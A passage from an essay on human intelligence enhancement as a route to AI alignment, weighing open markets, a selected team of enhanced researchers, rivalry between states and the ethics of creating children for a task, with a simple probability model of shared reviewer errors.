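If companies sold enhancement to whoever could pay, early customers would fund improvements that later made it cheaper. Supporters also point out that enhanced children would take years to grow up, which gives prices time to fall. A $50,000 service whose price fell by 10 per cent a year would cost about $6,000 by the time the first customers' children turned 20. Poorer families could then use it for their next child, but the children they already had would compete all their lives with enhanced people their own age.

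This arrangement would produce fewer alignment researchers than open access, and probably a worse mix of them. If the first customers for strong enhancement resembled today's customers for screening, many of the children would grow up around technology companies. That might make them unusually aware of AI risk or unusually keen to build AI. There is no evidence yet on which is more likely.

If a large early group of enhanced people became a close community, as Benson-Tilsen fears, AI companies might recruit them together, concentrating them in AI research instead of spreading them across society. Other people might trust the group too much because its members were so able, and the group might persuade governments to let it build something dangerous. Even without planning a takeover, the group would become very powerful if most of the people who designed AI systems, inspected them and advised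 governments about them came from the same few schools and trusted one another's judgement.

A simple formula shows why shared errors matter. Suppose there is a chance s that everyone in a group has the same misconception and misses a fatal flaw in an AI design. Otherwise, each of the n members misses the flaw independently with probability q. The chance that they all miss it is:

s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

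Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that enhanced reviewers all share a misconception that hides a flaw in a design, and that otherwise each reviewer independently has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. A single reviewer would then miss the flaw 24 per cent of the time, and a group of five would miss it just over 5 per cent of the time. Even a group of a hundred would miss it 5 per cent of the time. Adding one outsider who didn't share the misconception and had an even chance of noticing the flaw would halve the group's risk. But an unenhanced outsider might not be able to follow the design, and a society where only the rich had enhancement would have few enhanced outsiders to ask.

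Nobody has observed a group of enhanced people, so it is conjecture that they would be close-knit or make the same errors. Those from rival companies or countries might disagree as fiercely as anyone else.

### A small selected team

*Why would making humans smarter help?* describes a "crack team" of genetically engineered geniuses who would guide the world through the transition to superintelligence. The team might not be very small, because MIRI expects the work to take many researchers. MIRI presents this as one option among several, to be weighed against the danger of superintelligence, and doesn't propose restricting enhancement to this team.

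A selected team would apply the most ability directly to alignment. Its managers could choose people for their character as well as their intelligence, and keep the results away from careless developers. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, MIRI says people seem to have a chance of telling those who are actually kind from those who are somewhat sociopathic, though this would work only with adult candidates.

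The main danger is that the team, or whoever employed it, would control the first superintelligence that reliably followed instructions. MIRI calls it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. A well-designed institution may be the hardest of MIRI's proposed safeguards to get right. A government or billionaire who funded the team would expect influence over it. Outside inspectors could limit that influence only if they understood the work.

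The managers could raise the team from birth or hire it later from a much larger enhanced population. Suppose one enhanced person in a hundred chooses to work on alignment. A population of 10,000 would then supply 100 researchers without pressure, while a closed programme that raised 200 children would supply two. To get 100 researchers, the closed programme would need half of its children to choose alignment, which would give it a strong motive to pressure them. Hiring from a larger population avoids that motive, but it leaves 9,900 equally able people outside the institution.

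### Rivalry between states

Governments could also compete over enhancement. A country that banned it might worry that its neighbours' children would overtake its own, and a small country might permit it to attract investment. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggested that developers look for a country like Singapore or Costa Rica that is advanced enough to support the research and small enough to welcome the money. This competition could bring enhancement sooner, perhaps before anyone had tested it properly.

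Benson-Tilsen fears that if one government had an enhancement programme and refused to share it, others might hurry to build AGI to avoid falling behind. Suppose a rival discovers the programme when the first children are five. If it copies the method, its own enhanced children will always be at least five years younger, whereas AI might close the gap before either group grows up. He also suggests that governments willing to defy international pressure over enhancement would probably defy limits on AI, and that a government that forced people to use enhancement might force them into AI research.

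All of this is conjecture. Governments seldom react strongly to a threat that is 20 years away, and if superhuman AI is only a few years off, they have more urgent reasons to race. The danger would be greatest during a long halt to AI development, when enhanced people would have time to grow up and each country would be watching for signs that another meant to break the agreement. A secret team of enhanced AI researchers would look like such a sign. Sharing the enhancement method would remove much of the motive to race, which is another advantage of open access.

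### Could a fight over enhancement crowd out AI policy?

An international halt would need politicians to spend time on AI and countries to trust one another. Benson-Tilsen suggests that conflict over enhancement could interfere in several ways. Legislators might spend their time on embryos instead of AI. Governments that fell out over enhancement might refuse to sign a treaty on anything related. People without enhancement might feel they had no say in the future and stop pressing for AI to be regulated.

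Surveys show enough disagreement for a political fight. Nearly everyone in the survey that Harvard Medical School described, including many who supported embryo screening, had some concern about its effects on individuals or society. But a political fight wouldn't necessarily weaken AI policy. The same voters might distrust both technologies and demand rules for both, and parliaments routinely handle more than one controversial subject.

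MIRI's solution is to stop AI first and debate enhancement afterwards. This conflicts with Benson-Tilsen's advice to begin enhancement research early so that a pause can be shorter. Laboratory research might attract little attention, but a campaign to legalise heritable editing would start the debate over enhancement immediately, possibly while governments were still negotiating the halt to AI.

### Creating children for a task

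One objection is that even a programme that helped with alignment could wrong the children it produced, since they would exist because other people wanted a problem solved and would grow up knowing it. Benson-Tilsen warns of a version of this danger, that some parents who used enhancement might try to enlist their children in their own causes.

James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, told Michigan Public that parents might say, "We paid for you to be smart", and blame a child who did badly at school. Such disappointments would be common with today's methods, since the embryo with the highest score often doesn't become the cleverest sibling. Tabery's worry is a prediction, because the screened children are still too young for anyone to have studied how their parents' expectations affect them. The expectations could be much heavier if parents had paid for a child to help save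 the world.

Defenders can reply that people have always had children for mixed reasons, such as wanting an heir or help on the farm. Some countries also let parents choose an embryo whose tissue matches that of a sick sibling. Most people accept this if the parents will love the child for its own sake. But a donor child can finish the task early in life and then live as it likes, while alignment research could take up a whole career.

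Another reply draws on what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. If parents had not selected for intelligence, they would probably have transferred a different embryo, and the selected child would never have existed. So it is hard to say that selection made this child worse off, provided the child's life is worth living. The reply is weaker for editing, because the same embryo could have developed without the edits. It also doesn't excuse what adults do after the birth, such as restricting the child's education to useful subjects or treating a different career as a betrayal.

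The objection is strongest against a closed programme that needs its children to become alignment researchers. It is much weaker when parents want a child anyway, choose enhancement for the child's benefit and let the child choose a career. This arrangement would also be safer for AI, since people forced into the work would have little reason to be loyal to their employer. But a society could then pay for enhancement, wait 20 years and find that very few of the children wanted to work on alignment.
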